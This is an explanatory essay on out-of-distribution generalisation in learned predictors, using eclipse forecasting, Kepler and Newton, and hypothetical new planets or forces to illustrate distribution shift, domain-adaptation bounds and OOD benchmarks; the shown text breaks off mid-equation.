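# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned predictors: what happens when a new body or force appears

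## How eclipses are forecast from past records

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a forecasting method to stay accurate in conditions that differ from those that supplied its data. Eclipse forecasting illustrates why good results in familiar conditions do not guarantee it. Astronomers have forecast eclipses for some 2,600 years. For most of that time they had no theory of the forces that move the Moon, so they used a rule to extend the records of earlier eclipses. Such forecasts can be right for centuries and then go wrong when a new body arrives or a new force begins to act, because the old records contain no evidence of its effects.

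### Fitting and testing a predictor

A predictor is a rule, table or trained network that turns past observations into a forecast. Its input *x* might be the dates of the last fifty eclipses, and its output *f(x)* the date of the next one. The training data are past cases in which the right answer *y* is already on record. To fit the predictor, its maker measures how far the forecasts miss those answers, often by the mean squared error

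$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

and adjusts the numbers inside *f* until *E* is as small as possible. In a table those numbers are the entries. In a neural network they are the strengths of the connections, of which there may be billions.

A low error on the training data is little evidence of predictive skill, since a predictor that merely stored the answers would score perfectly. The usual remedy is to set part of the record aside, fit the predictor to the rest, and measure its error on the held-out part. This catches memorising, but it doesn't measure error under other conditions, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases. The range and frequency of situations in that source is the training distribution. A held-out test estimates the average error in-distribution, that is, on further cases from the same source. It contains no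 out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different distribution. Two predictors can therefore have the same held-out error but disagree completely about a sky with an extra planet, and the test cannot show which is more accurate there.

### The Saros table

The oldest well-documented method of predicting eclipses comes from Mesopotamia. People there wanted to predict eclipses because omen texts linked them to the king's death, and courts sometimes put a substitute on the throne until the danger had passed, as Lehoux (2024) explains in *Eclipses were once associated with the death of kings*.

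An eclipse happens only when the Sun, Earth and Moon are nearly in line. The Moon's orbit tilts by about 5° to the plane of Earth's orbit, so at most new and full Moons the Moon passes above or below the line through the Sun and Earth. A solar eclipse requires a new Moon close to a node, one of the two points where the Moon's path crosses that plane, and a lunar eclipse requires a full Moon close to one. The Moon's distance also affects a solar eclipse, because a nearby Moon looks larger and can cover the whole Sun. The Moon's phase, its position relative to the nodes and its distance each repeat over a month of slightly different length. The lengths below come from *Eclipses and the Saros* by the NASA astronomer Fred Espenak.

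| Month | What repeats | Mean length (days) | Number in one Saros | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synodic | Phase, new Moon to new Moon | 29.530589 | 223 | 6,585.321 |
| Draconic | Passage through the same node | 27.212221 | 242 | 6,585.357 |
| Anomalistic | Closest approach to Earth (perigee) | 27.554550 | 239 | 6,585.537 |

After 223 synodic months, or about 6,585.3 days, the Moon returns to the same phase. It is then 52 minutes short of the same position relative to the node and about five hours short of the same position relative to perigee. This period, called the Saros, lasts 18 years and 11 days (10 if it includes five leap years). Since this is close to a whole number of years, Earth is also at nearly the same distance from the Sun. So if there was an eclipse on a given date, there will very probably be a similar one a Saros later.

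The Moon's apparent size changes little between eclipses one Saros apart. Roy (1973), in *The Use of the Saros in Lunar Dynamical Studies*, followed a series of solar eclipses over four Saroses, from 1898 to 1970. The Moon's apparent radius grew by about 7 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) across these eclipses, whereas it can vary by about 120 arcseconds over the Moon's orbit. The location of the eclipse track changes a good deal, because the Saros is about a third of a day longer than a whole number of days. Earth therefore turns an extra 120° before the next eclipse in the series, and the track of a solar eclipse lands a third of the way round the globe to the west.

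The 52 minutes matter more in the long run. The Moon moves about 13.2° a day relative to its node, so it covers roughly 0.48° in 52 minutes, and each new Moon in a series falls that much further west relative to the node than the last. A typical solar series starts when the new Moon is about 18° east of the node and ends when it is about 18° west. At 0.48° per eclipse, crossing those 36° takes about 75 eclipses, or about 1,350 years. Both figures fall within the ranges Espenak gives for catalogued series, which have 69 to 87 eclipses and last 1,226 to 1,550 years.

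Saros series 145 began with a partial eclipse near the north pole in 1639, produced the total eclipse that crossed Europe in August 1999, and will end with its 77th eclipse in 3009. A forecaster who always adds one Saros to the date of the previous eclipse will be right 76 times in a row in this series. The next prediction, for 3027, will be wrong because the new Moon will have drifted too far from the node, even though no new body or force has appeared. New series start as old ones end, with about forty running at any time, and a forecaster who keeps observing can update the table.

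The Babylonian version covered every series at once. Brack-Bernsen and Steele reconstruct it in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*. Opportunities for a lunar eclipse usually come six months apart and occasionally five. The scribes divided each Saros of 223 months into 33 six-month intervals and five five-month intervals (33 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 223), which gave 38 eclipse possibilities. They spread the five short intervals as evenly as they could, creating groups of eight, seven, eight, seven and eight possibilities, and repeated the pattern in the Saros cycles that followed. They were using this scheme by about 575 BC, perhaps earlier.

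To forecast the hour of an eclipse, Babylonian astronomers took the recorded start of the eclipse one Saros earlier and added the excess of the Saros over 6,585 whole days. This excess averages eight hours but varies between about six and nine, because the Sun and Moon do not move across the sky at constant speed. A surviving tablet lists values that rise by 20 minutes a year from 6 hours 20 minutes to 9 hours 20 minutes, then fall at the same rate, completing the cycle in 18 years. Brack-Bernsen and Steele think functions like this one probably supplied the hours in the forecasts. The function is a crude zigzag rather than a smooth curve, but it tracks the real variation well.

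*Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compared 61 Babylonian forecasts of solar eclipses with modern computation and found that every one matched an eclipse visible somewhere on Earth, though often far from Babylon. The predicted times were typically off by just under two hours for solar eclipses and just over one hour for lunar ones. The paper found no sign that the timing improved over the Late Babylonian period.

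One large compilation of lunar eclipses, when complete, probably covered 747 to 315 BC, which is 24 Saroses of 38 eclipse possibilities each. A statistician could fit such a scheme to the first 23 Saroses and test it on the last. It would very likely pass, and deservedly. But the Earth, Moon and Sun and the forces between them were the same in all 24, so the test would not show what happens to the forecasts if those bodies or forces change.

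### Fitted ellipses

The Saros table yields eclipses and nothing in between. A geometrical orbit gives a position for every moment, and the forecaster then looks for moments when the Sun, Earth and Moon line up. The standard geometry is Johannes Kepler's. In the early seventeenth century he worked through Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, whose orbit would not fit a circle, and arrived at three laws, which NASA's *Orbits and Kepler's Laws* (2008) states as follows:

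- Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.
- The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves fastest when it is nearest the Sun.
- The square of the orbital period *T* is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis *a* (half the ellipse's long diameter): *T*² ∝ *a*³.

Kepler's third law already lets us calculate values that aren't in the table. Saturn takes 10,759 days to orbit the Sun and Earth takes 365, so we can work out, without measuring the distance separately, that Saturn's orbit is (10,759/365)^(2/3), or about 9.5, times as large as Earth's.

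Six numbers define a Kepler orbit: its size, its eccentricity (how elongated it is), its tilt, the direction of the node, the direction of closest approach, and the body's position on the ellipse at a chosen date. Fitting an orbit means adjusting these numbers until the computed positions match observations. Espenak notes in *Eclipses and the Moon's Orbit* that, for the Moon, any one set of six is strictly valid only for an instant. The eccentricity at perigee ranges from 0.0255 to 0.0775, the long axis of the orbit turns full circle in 8.85 years, and the nodes do so in the opposite direction in 18.6 years.

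A common fix is to let the six numbers that describe an orbit change at a steady rate, which accounts for a disturbance only as far as steady change can reproduce its effect. *Planetary Orbital Elements*, a table from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, does this for the planets over 250 years. The drifting ellipses match the inner planets to about 25 arcseconds. For Saturn the error reaches about 600 arcseconds, a third of the Moon's apparent width, mainly because Jupiter's pull changes Saturn's motion in ways a steady drift cannot reproduce.

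### Calculation from forces

Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, which he published in 1687, replaces the choice of curve with a rule for the force. Any two bodies attract each other with a force

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between their centres and *G* is a constant of nature. Kepler's ellipses follow from it when only two bodies are present. With three or more there is in general no simple formula for the orbits, and the forecaster proceeds in small steps. For each body *i*, add up the pulls of all the others to get its acceleration:

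$$\mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{j\neq i} G\,m_j\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_j-\mathbf{r}_i}{|\mathbf{r}_j-\mathbf{r}_i|^3}.$$

A simulation uses a body's acceleration to update its velocity over a short interval, uses the velocity to update its position, then recomputes the forces from the new positions and repeats. It predicts an eclipse whenever one body's shadow falls on another.

Modern tables of the Sun, Moon and planets come from orbits that are integrated numerically and fitted to observations. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) describes two such tables, fitted to observations from the ground and from spacecraft. The fit adjusts quantities such as starting positions and velocities but leaves the form of the physical law unchanged. The results still depend on which forces are assumed. DE440 covers the years 1550 to 2650 and includes friction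 between the Moon's liquid core and its solid mantle. That term makes the calculation diverge when it runs far back in time, so DE441 leaves it out. DE441 covers the years −13,200 to +17,191 but is somewhat less accurate for the present century.

Newton's law also accounts for the Saros itself. Chalub shows in *The Saros cycle* (2009) how to obtain all three months from just two measured periods, the year *T*<sub>y</sub> and the sidereal month *T*₀ = 27.32 days, which is the time the Moon takes to go round once relative to the stars. The synodic month is a matter of proportion. While the Moon completes a circuit the Earth moves on, and the Moon has to catch up with the new direction of the Sun, which gives

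$$T_s = \frac{T_0\,T_y}{T_y - T_0} \approx 29.53 \text{ days}.$$

To derive the draconic month, Chalub spreads the Sun's mass into a ring around the Earth, which represents the Sun's average effect over a year, and calculates the torque that this ring exerts on the tilted lunar orbit. The torque makes the nodes move backwards, so the Moon reaches its node a little early. A related calculation shows that the perigee moves forwards, which makes the anomalistic month a little long.

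The derived month lengths are accurate to within 0.02 per cent, but an error of that size adds up to 1.3 days over a Saros. The Saros is useful because whole numbers of different kinds of month match to within 52 minutes, so nobody could have picked out the number 223 from this derivation alone. Month lengths taken from long records are far more exact, and a table built on them will be more accurate than a rough calculation from the correct law for as long as conditions stay the same.

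### The Sun's pull inside the Saros

Chalub's derivation also shows that the Saros depends on the Sun's pull on the Moon, which the Babylonian scheme does not include. According to Espenak, this pull is more than twice as strong as the Earth's. The Moon stays with the Earth because the Sun accelerates both almost equally, but the small difference keeps the Moon's orbit turning. Roy reports that the Moon's perigee advances by 146,435 arcseconds a year (about 41°), and that the Sun causes all but about 8 arcseconds of this. The nodes retreat by 69,679 arcseconds a year, and the Sun causes all but about 7 of those. The other planets and the slightly non-spherical shapes of the Earth and Moon cause the rest.

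If the Sun lit the Moon but did not disturb its orbit, and the year and the sidereal month were unchanged, the nodes would stand almost still and the draconic month would be practically equal to the sidereal month. The Moon would complete 241.03 circuits in 223 synodic months, so the new Moon at the end of each cycle would fall more than 10° further from the node than the one before it, compared with half a degree in reality. A series would last three or four eclipses. The Babylonian count of 242 draconic months per cycle therefore in effect measures the Sun's pull on the Moon's orbit.

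The Sun's pull also changes the shape and tilt of the Moon's orbit from month to month, but these changes mostly cancel over one Saros. Roy points out that when a full Moon occurs at a node, with the Moon and Sun both at their closest to Earth, the motion afterwards mirrors the motion before. About nine years and five days later, a second, nearly exact mirror arrangement occurs at a new Moon, with the Moon at its farthest. The changes that build up in the first half of the Saros are therefore almost undone in the second.

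Edmond Halley saw a practical use for the Saros before he knew Newton's theory. According to Whewell's nineteenth-century history of science, Halley guessed that all the Moon's irregularities would recur after one Saros. If so, an astronomer could measure the errors of the lunar tables through a single period and apply the same corrections in every later one. Newton's theory explained why: the irregularities the Sun causes depend on where the Moon stands relative to the Sun, the node and the farthest point of its orbit, and those positions recur together. Halley took over the Greenwich observatory in 1720, at 63, with little hope of living through the eighteen years of observation the plan required.

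Both Halley's corrections and the Babylonian scheme worked because the Sun was pulling on the Moon in every year of the record. A scribe could make use of that pull without suspecting that it existed. If a new body, absent throughout the record, lengthened the draconic month by one minute, the change would add up to four hours over 242 months. Each new Moon in a series would then slip by about 2.7° relative to the node, and a series of 75 eclipses would shrink to about 13. The Saros table would still list the old dates, and a drifting ellipse would keep its old drift until someone refitted it to new observations. The calculation from forces can include the new body as one more term in the sum, but its forecast will also be wrong until someone supplies the body's mass, position and velocity.

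## What kinds of change a new body or force brings to the data

A forecaster can meet unfamiliar conditions without any change in the laws of motion. For example, a planet farther out than any on record obeys the same gravity as the rest. An unnoticed body causes a worse problem, because the same recorded positions are now followed by different ones. Statisticians distinguish these cases by splitting the data into inputs and outcomes. Let *X* be the recorded past positions and *Y* the next position of one of the bodies. *P(X)* is the distribution of the inputs, or how often each pattern of past positions occurs. *P(Y|X)* is the distribution of the next position given a particular past. If the measurements are exact and the inputs are complete, the laws of motion determine the next position, so *P(Y|X)* puts all its weight on a single value.

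A distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those in which someone later uses the predictor. It is a covariate shift if *P(X)* changes but *P(Y|X)* does not ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input). It is a mechanism change, which most of the machine-learning literature calls concept shift, if *P(Y|X)* changes.

It also matters whether the new inputs fall inside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region where its data lie. Under the exact definition in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), a point belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. If planets near the Sun become more common than they were in the training data, *P(X)* changes but the support does not. The old records still contain relevant answers in that case, but they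 contain none for inputs outside the support.

### Four newcomers to one planetary system

Take a star with the Sun's mass and planets between 0.4 and 10 astronomical units away (1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun). Record every planet's position once a day against the distant stars, and let the planets be so light that only the star's pull matters. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, make the same simplification in the simulated orbits on which they train a neural network. Over a step Δ*t* as short as a day, Newton's law gives a planet's next position almost exactly from its last two:

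$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}) = -\,GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{r}|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the star. At the Earth's distance, a planet travels about 2.6 million km a day, and the bend is about 44,000 km.

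A new planet at 30 AU, about where Neptune orbits, changes *P(X)* because no training planet was ever there, but it leaves *P(Y|X)* unchanged because the same formula still gives the next position. This is a covariate shift, and a predictor with these inputs can succeed, as Newton's formula does. But a predictor can fit the training data without agreeing with the formula at 30 AU. A rule that follows the inverse-square law out to 10 AU and does something else beyond has the same training error as Newton's formula. Which rule a learner finds depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others.

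The kind of shift an unfamiliar mass causes depends on which body has it and on the predictor's inputs. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, so if only the star pulls on it, a planet ten times heavier than any on record follows the same path as a light one, and the recorded positions show no shift. If the star is twice as heavy, the path bends twice as much after the same two past positions, which is a mechanism change for a predictor that receives two positions. Three positions are enough to calculate the acceleration, and multiplying that by the squared distance gives *GM*. For a predictor that receives three, the heavier star is therefore only a covariate shift.

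In the next case, the planets are heavy enough to pull on one another, and the input lists each planet's mass beside its positions. The training systems have up to nine planets. A new system has a tenth, with its own line in the input, so it is outside the training support. The law is unchanged, but the sum of pulls on each planet gains one term. A predictor can succeed if it computes a pull for each pair of bodies and adds them up. A table with nine columns has no place for the tenth planet. A predictor that accepts the tenth line but ignores it has the same problem as one whose data never included the planet.

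That problem is much harder. Suppose nobody lists the newcomer, and let *C* be a hidden variable, something that affects the outcome but is not among the inputs. Here *C* is the body's mass and position, or its absence. Then

$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_{c} P(Y\mid X, C=c)\,P(C=c\mid X).$$

The first factor on the right is the law of gravity with every body included, and it stays fixed. The second factor changes from having all its probability on "absent" in the training data to having it all on "present". So *P(Y|X)* changes even though the physics does not. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives a medical example. A model that predicts heart disease from obesity in the general population can do badly among recent smokers, who often weigh less and have more heart disease. The risk given weight alone differs between the two groups,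 even though the risk given both weight and smoking may be the same.

In the planetary example, suppose the unrecorded body has Jupiter's mass, about 1/1,047 of the Sun's, and passes 1 AU from a planet that is itself 1 AU from the star. It shifts the planet's next daily position by about 42 km, so the correct prediction from the same two recorded positions differs by that much before and after the body arrives. A predictor can give only one answer for those inputs. If the two situations are equally common, the answer with the lowest mean squared error is the midpoint, which is 21 km wrong every time. Neither a larger network nor more data with the same inputs can improve on it. The forecast for a single day is still quite good, but if the extra pull kept its size and direction for a month, a forecast made at the start would be about 19,000 km out.

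The records also leave open whether a body arrived at all. Compare a sky that has a hidden body of mass *m* at position **c**(*t*) with a sky that has no such body but a different law of force, in which every recorded body has the additional acceleration

$$\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{r},t) = G\,m\,\frac{\mathbf{c}(t)-\mathbf{r}}{|\mathbf{c}(t)-\mathbf{r}|^{3}}.$$

When an unrecorded body and a changed force law would produce the same motion in the recorded bodies, *P(Y|X)* is the same in both cases, so they are indistinguishable to a predictor that receives only the recorded bodies' positions.

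A hidden variable does not harm predictions as long as its distribution stays the same, as the Sun's pull did throughout the Babylonian records. A longer history can also partly reveal a hidden variable, since the intruder leaves traces in the planets' recent paths. A predictor could in principle infer the intruder's mass and position from those traces, but one fitted only to undisturbed orbits has had no examples from which to learn how.

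Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study hidden variables that influence both *X* and *Y*. When such a variable shifts, *P(X)* and *P(Y|X)* can change together. The relation that stays fixed involves the hidden variable, so the observed data don't contain it. In one of their simulations, *Y* rises with *X* within every environment, yet a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes the other way. Several methods designed for out-of-distribution data made a similar mistake. Adding a recorded quantity that carries information about the hidden variable improved the forecasts. An astronomer could use the recorded wobble of a second planet in this way.

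The last case is a new force. Suppose a thin gas fills the system, so that each planet feels a drag proportional to its velocity **v**, and its acceleration becomes −*GM***r**/|**r**|³ − *k***v**. *P(Y|X)* then changes for every moving planet. The inputs are still sufficient, because two positions give the velocity, so a predictor refitted to the new conditions can succeed. However, no single function of two positions is right both before and after the gas appears. *P(X)* then changes as well. Under weak drag, the radius of a nearly circular orbit shrinks as *e*<sup>−2*kt*</sup>, and the planet speeds up as it moves inward. A planet that starts at 1 AU reaches 0.4 AU, the inner edge of the training data, when *kt* is about 0.46.

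Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Dynamics through Physics-Guided Augmentation*, distinguish environmental shifts, in which physical parameters or boundary conditions differ, from temporal shifts, in which the data drift as a system evolves. Drag causes both. One could also treat the density of the gas as a hidden variable, which would restore an unchanged law, *P(Y|X,C)*. The difference from a hidden planet is mainly practical. Constant drag gives the forecaster one more number to account for, while a hidden planet moves, so the forecaster must predict its motion too.

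### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a predictor can do after a shift. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether the full Moon of a given month can bring an eclipse. It compares a source, which supplied the training data, with a target, where someone uses the predictor. For every predictor *h* in a set *H* of candidates,

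$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

Here *ε<sub>T</sub>*(*h*) and *ε<sub>S</sub>*(*h*) are the fractions of cases that *h* gets wrong on the target and on the source. The middle term, half the divergence *d*, measures how far the input distributions *D<sub>S</sub>* and *D<sub>T</sub>* differ in how often they make two candidates disagree. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of candidates, between the pair's rate of disagreement on source inputs and its rate on target inputs. The joint error *λ* is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one candidate achieves.

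To prove the bound, let *h\** be the candidate with the smallest total error. *h* can be wrong on the target only where *h\** is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where at least one is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound. The published version also has a term for the sampling error in estimating the divergence, and this term shrinks as the samples grow.

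The divergence involves only inputs, so a forecaster can estimate it from new positions before knowing the outcomes, but measuring *λ* requires outcomes from after the change. In the Saros scheme, *λ* can be large even when the divergence is zero. The scheme's input is a month's place in the cycle of 223, and each place comes round as regularly after a new body arrives as before. Suppose the candidates are all possible tables with 223 yes-or-no entries. If the new body eventually moved all 38 eclipse possibilities to other months, 76 entries would change. Any table would be wrong about each of those entries either before or after the change, so *λ* would be 76/223, or about a third. The old table's error rate after the change would also be 76/223.

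None of the newcomers affects the source error, which depends only on old data. Their effects on the other two terms are as follows.

| Newcomer | Divergence between inputs | Joint error *λ* |
|---|---|---|
| Planet at 30 AU | Large if the candidates can disagree there | Zero if Newton's rule is a candidate |
| Recorded tenth planet | At its maximum if the candidates can react to the number of bodies | Zero if a sum over pairs is a candidate |
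| Unrecorded body | Small at first | Above zero, and larger the stronger the pull |
| Drag | Small at first, growing as orbits shrink | Above zero, and larger the stronger the drag |

The divergence depends on how varied the candidates are. A set that contains only Newton's rule has zero divergence everywhere, because it has no second rule to differ from, but its *λ* is large as soon as drag appears. A very flexible set has a large divergence for almost any new input. The bound is also only an upper limit, so when half the divergence equals 1, as it can with a tenth planet, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 100 per cent, and a predictor that adds up pulls may still be perfect.

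The same paper gives a simpler bound whose last term is the average difference between the right answers in the source and in the target. The paper says this difference should be small in practice. That is reasonable for its examples, such as a spam filter that moves to a new user, but an unrecorded planet or a new force makes the difference large.

### What no method can guarantee

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can avoid these terms in general, even if it uses the new inputs as well as the old data. They considered three assumptions: that *P(Y|X)* stays the same, that the divergence is small, and that the joint error is small. The last two together are enough for learning to succeed, but an unchanged *P(Y|X)* with only one of them is not.

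In their simplest example, source and target points alternate along a line. Every source point has the answer 0 and every target point the answer 1. Because no point belongs to both groups, the same *P(Y|X)* can hold for both, which satisfies the covariate-shift assumption. The candidate predictors are threshold rules, which give 1 below some cut and 0 above it. With *n* points of each kind, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 1/*n*, so the inputs look almost the same. Yet the best threshold has a joint error of (*n* − 1)/*n*. As *n* grows, the divergence goes to zero and the joint error goes to one.

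The general proof uses two possible worlds that agree on everything the learner receives but give opposite answers on the target. Any prediction that is right in one world is wrong in the other, so the learner's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100 per cent. So for any method, and any amount of data of this kind, there is a world in which the method has at least an even chance of getting at least half the target cases wrong. In astronomy, the two worlds could be two skies with the same records up to tonight, with a new body about to arrive in only one of them.

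The paper also examines a common remedy, re-weighting the training data so that cases resembling the new ones count for more. In one example this reduces the target error from 100 per cent to almost nothing. In a second, the training data are the same but the answers on the target are reversed, and re-weighting raises the error from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Re-weighting assumes that old answers still hold for similar inputs, and an unrecorded body breaks that assumption. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also notes that the classical method does not apply where the training data fail to cover the target. For example, if the training data contain only planets within 10 AU, re-weighting them cannot produce a planet at 30 AU.

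Another remedy trains a network to represent source and target inputs so that they look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that such a representation, even with low source error, does not guarantee success on the target. More data will not always help either. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of samples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. The paper also identifies settings in which unlabelled target inputs provably help.

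Later theory has made these limits more precise but has not removed them. Chen and Xia point out that the average difference between old and new answers is not well defined when the supports differ, because the old data don't determine any answers outside their own support. They instead pair each new input with nearby old ones and compare the answers across each pair. The resulting bound covers numerical forecasts, noise and hidden variables. However, a planet at 30 AU moves differently from its nearest partners at 10 AU, so the measure shows a change in the relation between input and output even though the physical law is the same.

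Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, gives the learner training data with answers and new inputs without them. The learner either returns a predictor with a guarantee or declines because the inputs have changed. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extended this to numerical forecasts and neural networks, with no assumptions about the new inputs. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improved the bound for yes-or-no questions. Stavropoulos looks for a predictor that disagrees with each candidate on new inputs at most slightly more often than that candidate errs on the training data, whereas the usual method looks for low training error. This removes the training error from the bound and leaves a divergence term and *λ*.

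As Stavropoulos says, *λ* is unavoidable in the worst case, and the learner generally cannot estimate it without answers from the target. The option to refuse does not protect against a hidden new body or force, because the definition requires the learner to accept whenever the old and new inputs have the same distribution. A learner given the Saros calendar would therefore have to accept. Its guarantee would still be true because it includes *λ*, but it would allow the old table's error of one third.

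*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that deep-learning methods without suitable built-in structure generally cannot learn how a system evolves over time in regions that the training data does not cover. Its framework concerns systems with several attractors, the long-run patterns into which different starting points settle. Frictionless orbits have no attractors, so the proof does not carry over directly to planets, though the planet at 30 AU poses much the same difficulty.

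### Comets, tenth planets and misleading benchmarks

Whether a case is out-of-distribution can be hard to settle, partly because it depends on the predictor's inputs. Halley's comet last passed the Sun in 1986 and is due back in 2061. If the input is the date, 2061 lies outside every record and the forecast is an extrapolation. If the input is the comet's last few positions, the next visit lies inside the support because it largely retraces earlier ones. Jupiter is in a different place at each return and pulls the comet a little differently. A predictor that omits Jupiter has a hidden variable but not necessarily a shift, because Jupiter's position also varied across past returns. The resulting errors will appear in a held-out test if the record covers enough returns. If Jupiter had arrived after 1986, its pull would be a shift, because the records of earlier returns would not include its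 effect.

The effect of adding a tenth planet depends largely on whether planets pull on one another. In the simplified orbits that Vafa and colleagues used, they do not, so the other nine planets follow exactly the same paths as before. The input list is longer than any in training, but each planet moves in a familiar way. If the planets do pull on one another, the sum of forces on each planet has an extra term, but every pair of bodies in that sum may still have masses and a separation well within the training range. In that case, the situation is more familiar than one would expect from the number of planets alone.

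*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examines a very similar case, in which models trained on compounds with fewer than five elements are tested on compounds with five or more. The paper distinguishes two ways a test can be out-of-distribution. It is statistically out-of-distribution if some attribute, such as the number of elements, is distributed differently from training. It is representationally out-of-distribution if the test cases fall outside the region that the training data occupy in the model's own numerical description of materials. In this case, 92 per cent of the structures with five or more elements were inside the training region. The error on them was even lower than on ordinary held-out data. The paper therefore disputes the claim, made by some materials scientists, that accurate predictions for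 these compounds show an emergent ability of large networks.

Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests, each holding back from training every material with a certain element or a certain kind of crystal symmetry. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. They were scored with *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. When one element was held back from a large database, a graph neural network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85 per cent of the tests, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 per cent.

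Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. When the researchers held back oxygen in another database, 87 per cent of the oxygen compounds fell outside the training region, and *R*² for those was close to zero. For hydrogen, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million structures made the error five times larger. The region's boundary is a matter of judgement because it depends on a two-dimensional projection and a density threshold, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that density does not track error perfectly. The boundary still separated easy cases from hard ones much better than the identity of the missing element did.

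Whether a new body falls outside the range of the training data depends largely on how the model describes its inputs. ALIGNN describes an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an element missing from training can lie between familiar ones. A language model in the same study treated each element as a word and did worst in most of the tests with an element held out of training. Likewise, a planet described by its mass and distance may lie between two known planets, but it is entirely new to the model if described only by its name.

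A benchmark can also shift the answers more than the inputs. *TabularMath* (2026) turns arithmetic problems into tables and reserves those with the largest answers for its out-of-distribution test. Nearly every answer in that test exceeds the training range, but in 82.3 per cent of the cases all the main inputs lie within it. PySR, a program that searches for formulas, averaged 76.5 per cent accuracy on those cases and 69.8 per cent on the rest.

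A simple check is to measure how far each test case lies from its nearest training example. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), a study of networks that write programs, reports distances close to zero for its interpolation test set and clearly larger ones for its extrapolation test set. The same check would flag the planet at 30 AU. It would miss an unrecorded body that had just arrived, because the recorded positions would still be close to those in the training data, even though the motion that followed them had changed.

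## Why accurate orbits do not reveal the law behind them

Newton's law gives good forecasts for most of the newcomers described so far, given their masses and positions. But a predictor can fit many accurate orbits without learning that law or an equivalent, because several laws can fit the same orbits equally well, a problem philosophers of science call under-determination. Those laws can still disagree completely about what a new body would do.

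### What an orbit measures

Suppose a planet of mass *m* is at distance *r* from the Sun, whose mass is *M*. The planet's mass times its acceleration *a* equals the force on it, so

$$m\,a=\frac{GMm}{r^2}\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a=\frac{GM}{r^2}.$$

The planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so heavy and light planets that start with the same position and velocity follow almost the same path. (The Sun moves a little too, but even for Jupiter this changes the period by only about one part in 2,100.) An orbit therefore gives the mass of the central body, in the combination *GM*, but almost no information about the mass of the orbiting body. This is a problem when a new body appears, because its mass determines how much it disturbs the others.

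To get the acceleration from observations, take a circular orbit with period *T*. The planet covers a distance 2π*r* in that time, so its speed is *v* = 2π*r*/*T*. Motion in a circle requires an inward acceleration of *v*²/*r*, which gives

$$a=\frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2}.$$

If the Earth's orbit is treated as a circle, the Earth accelerates towards the Sun at 5.9 millimetres per second per second, and the orbit gives this value at only one distance, 1 AU. An inverse-square pull, a constant pull and one that grows with distance can all be scaled to match it there. Under any of them, the Earth would follow the same circle in the same year.

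An elliptical orbit is more informative than a circular one because the planet's distance from the Sun varies. An ellipse with the Sun at one focus requires an inverse-square pull over the range of distances the planet covers, whereas a pull proportional to distance gives an ellipse with the Sun at its centre. But the Earth's distance varies by only 1.7 per cent either way, so its orbit gives little evidence of the Sun's pull at Saturn's distance.

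Other planets fill in more distances. Kepler's third law says that *T*² = *kr*³, with the same constant *k* for every planet. Substituting this into the formula for the acceleration gives

$$a=\frac{4\pi^2 r}{k r^3}=\frac{4\pi^2}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{r^2},$$

which is the argument in ThatsMaths' *k3 implies the inverse square law* (2019). Saturn's orbit is 9.54 times as large as the Earth's and takes 29.46 times as long, so its acceleration is 9.54/29.46², or 1/91, of the Earth's, and 9.54² is 91. *Newtonian Gravitation*, a web page on the same derivation, adds that Kepler's laws nowhere mention a planet's mass. The acceleration cannot depend on it either, so the force on each planet must be proportional to the planet's mass.

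Strictly, all this holds only at distances where there are planets. Consider the law

$$a(r)=\frac{GM}{r^2}\,\bigl(1+h(r)\bigr),$$

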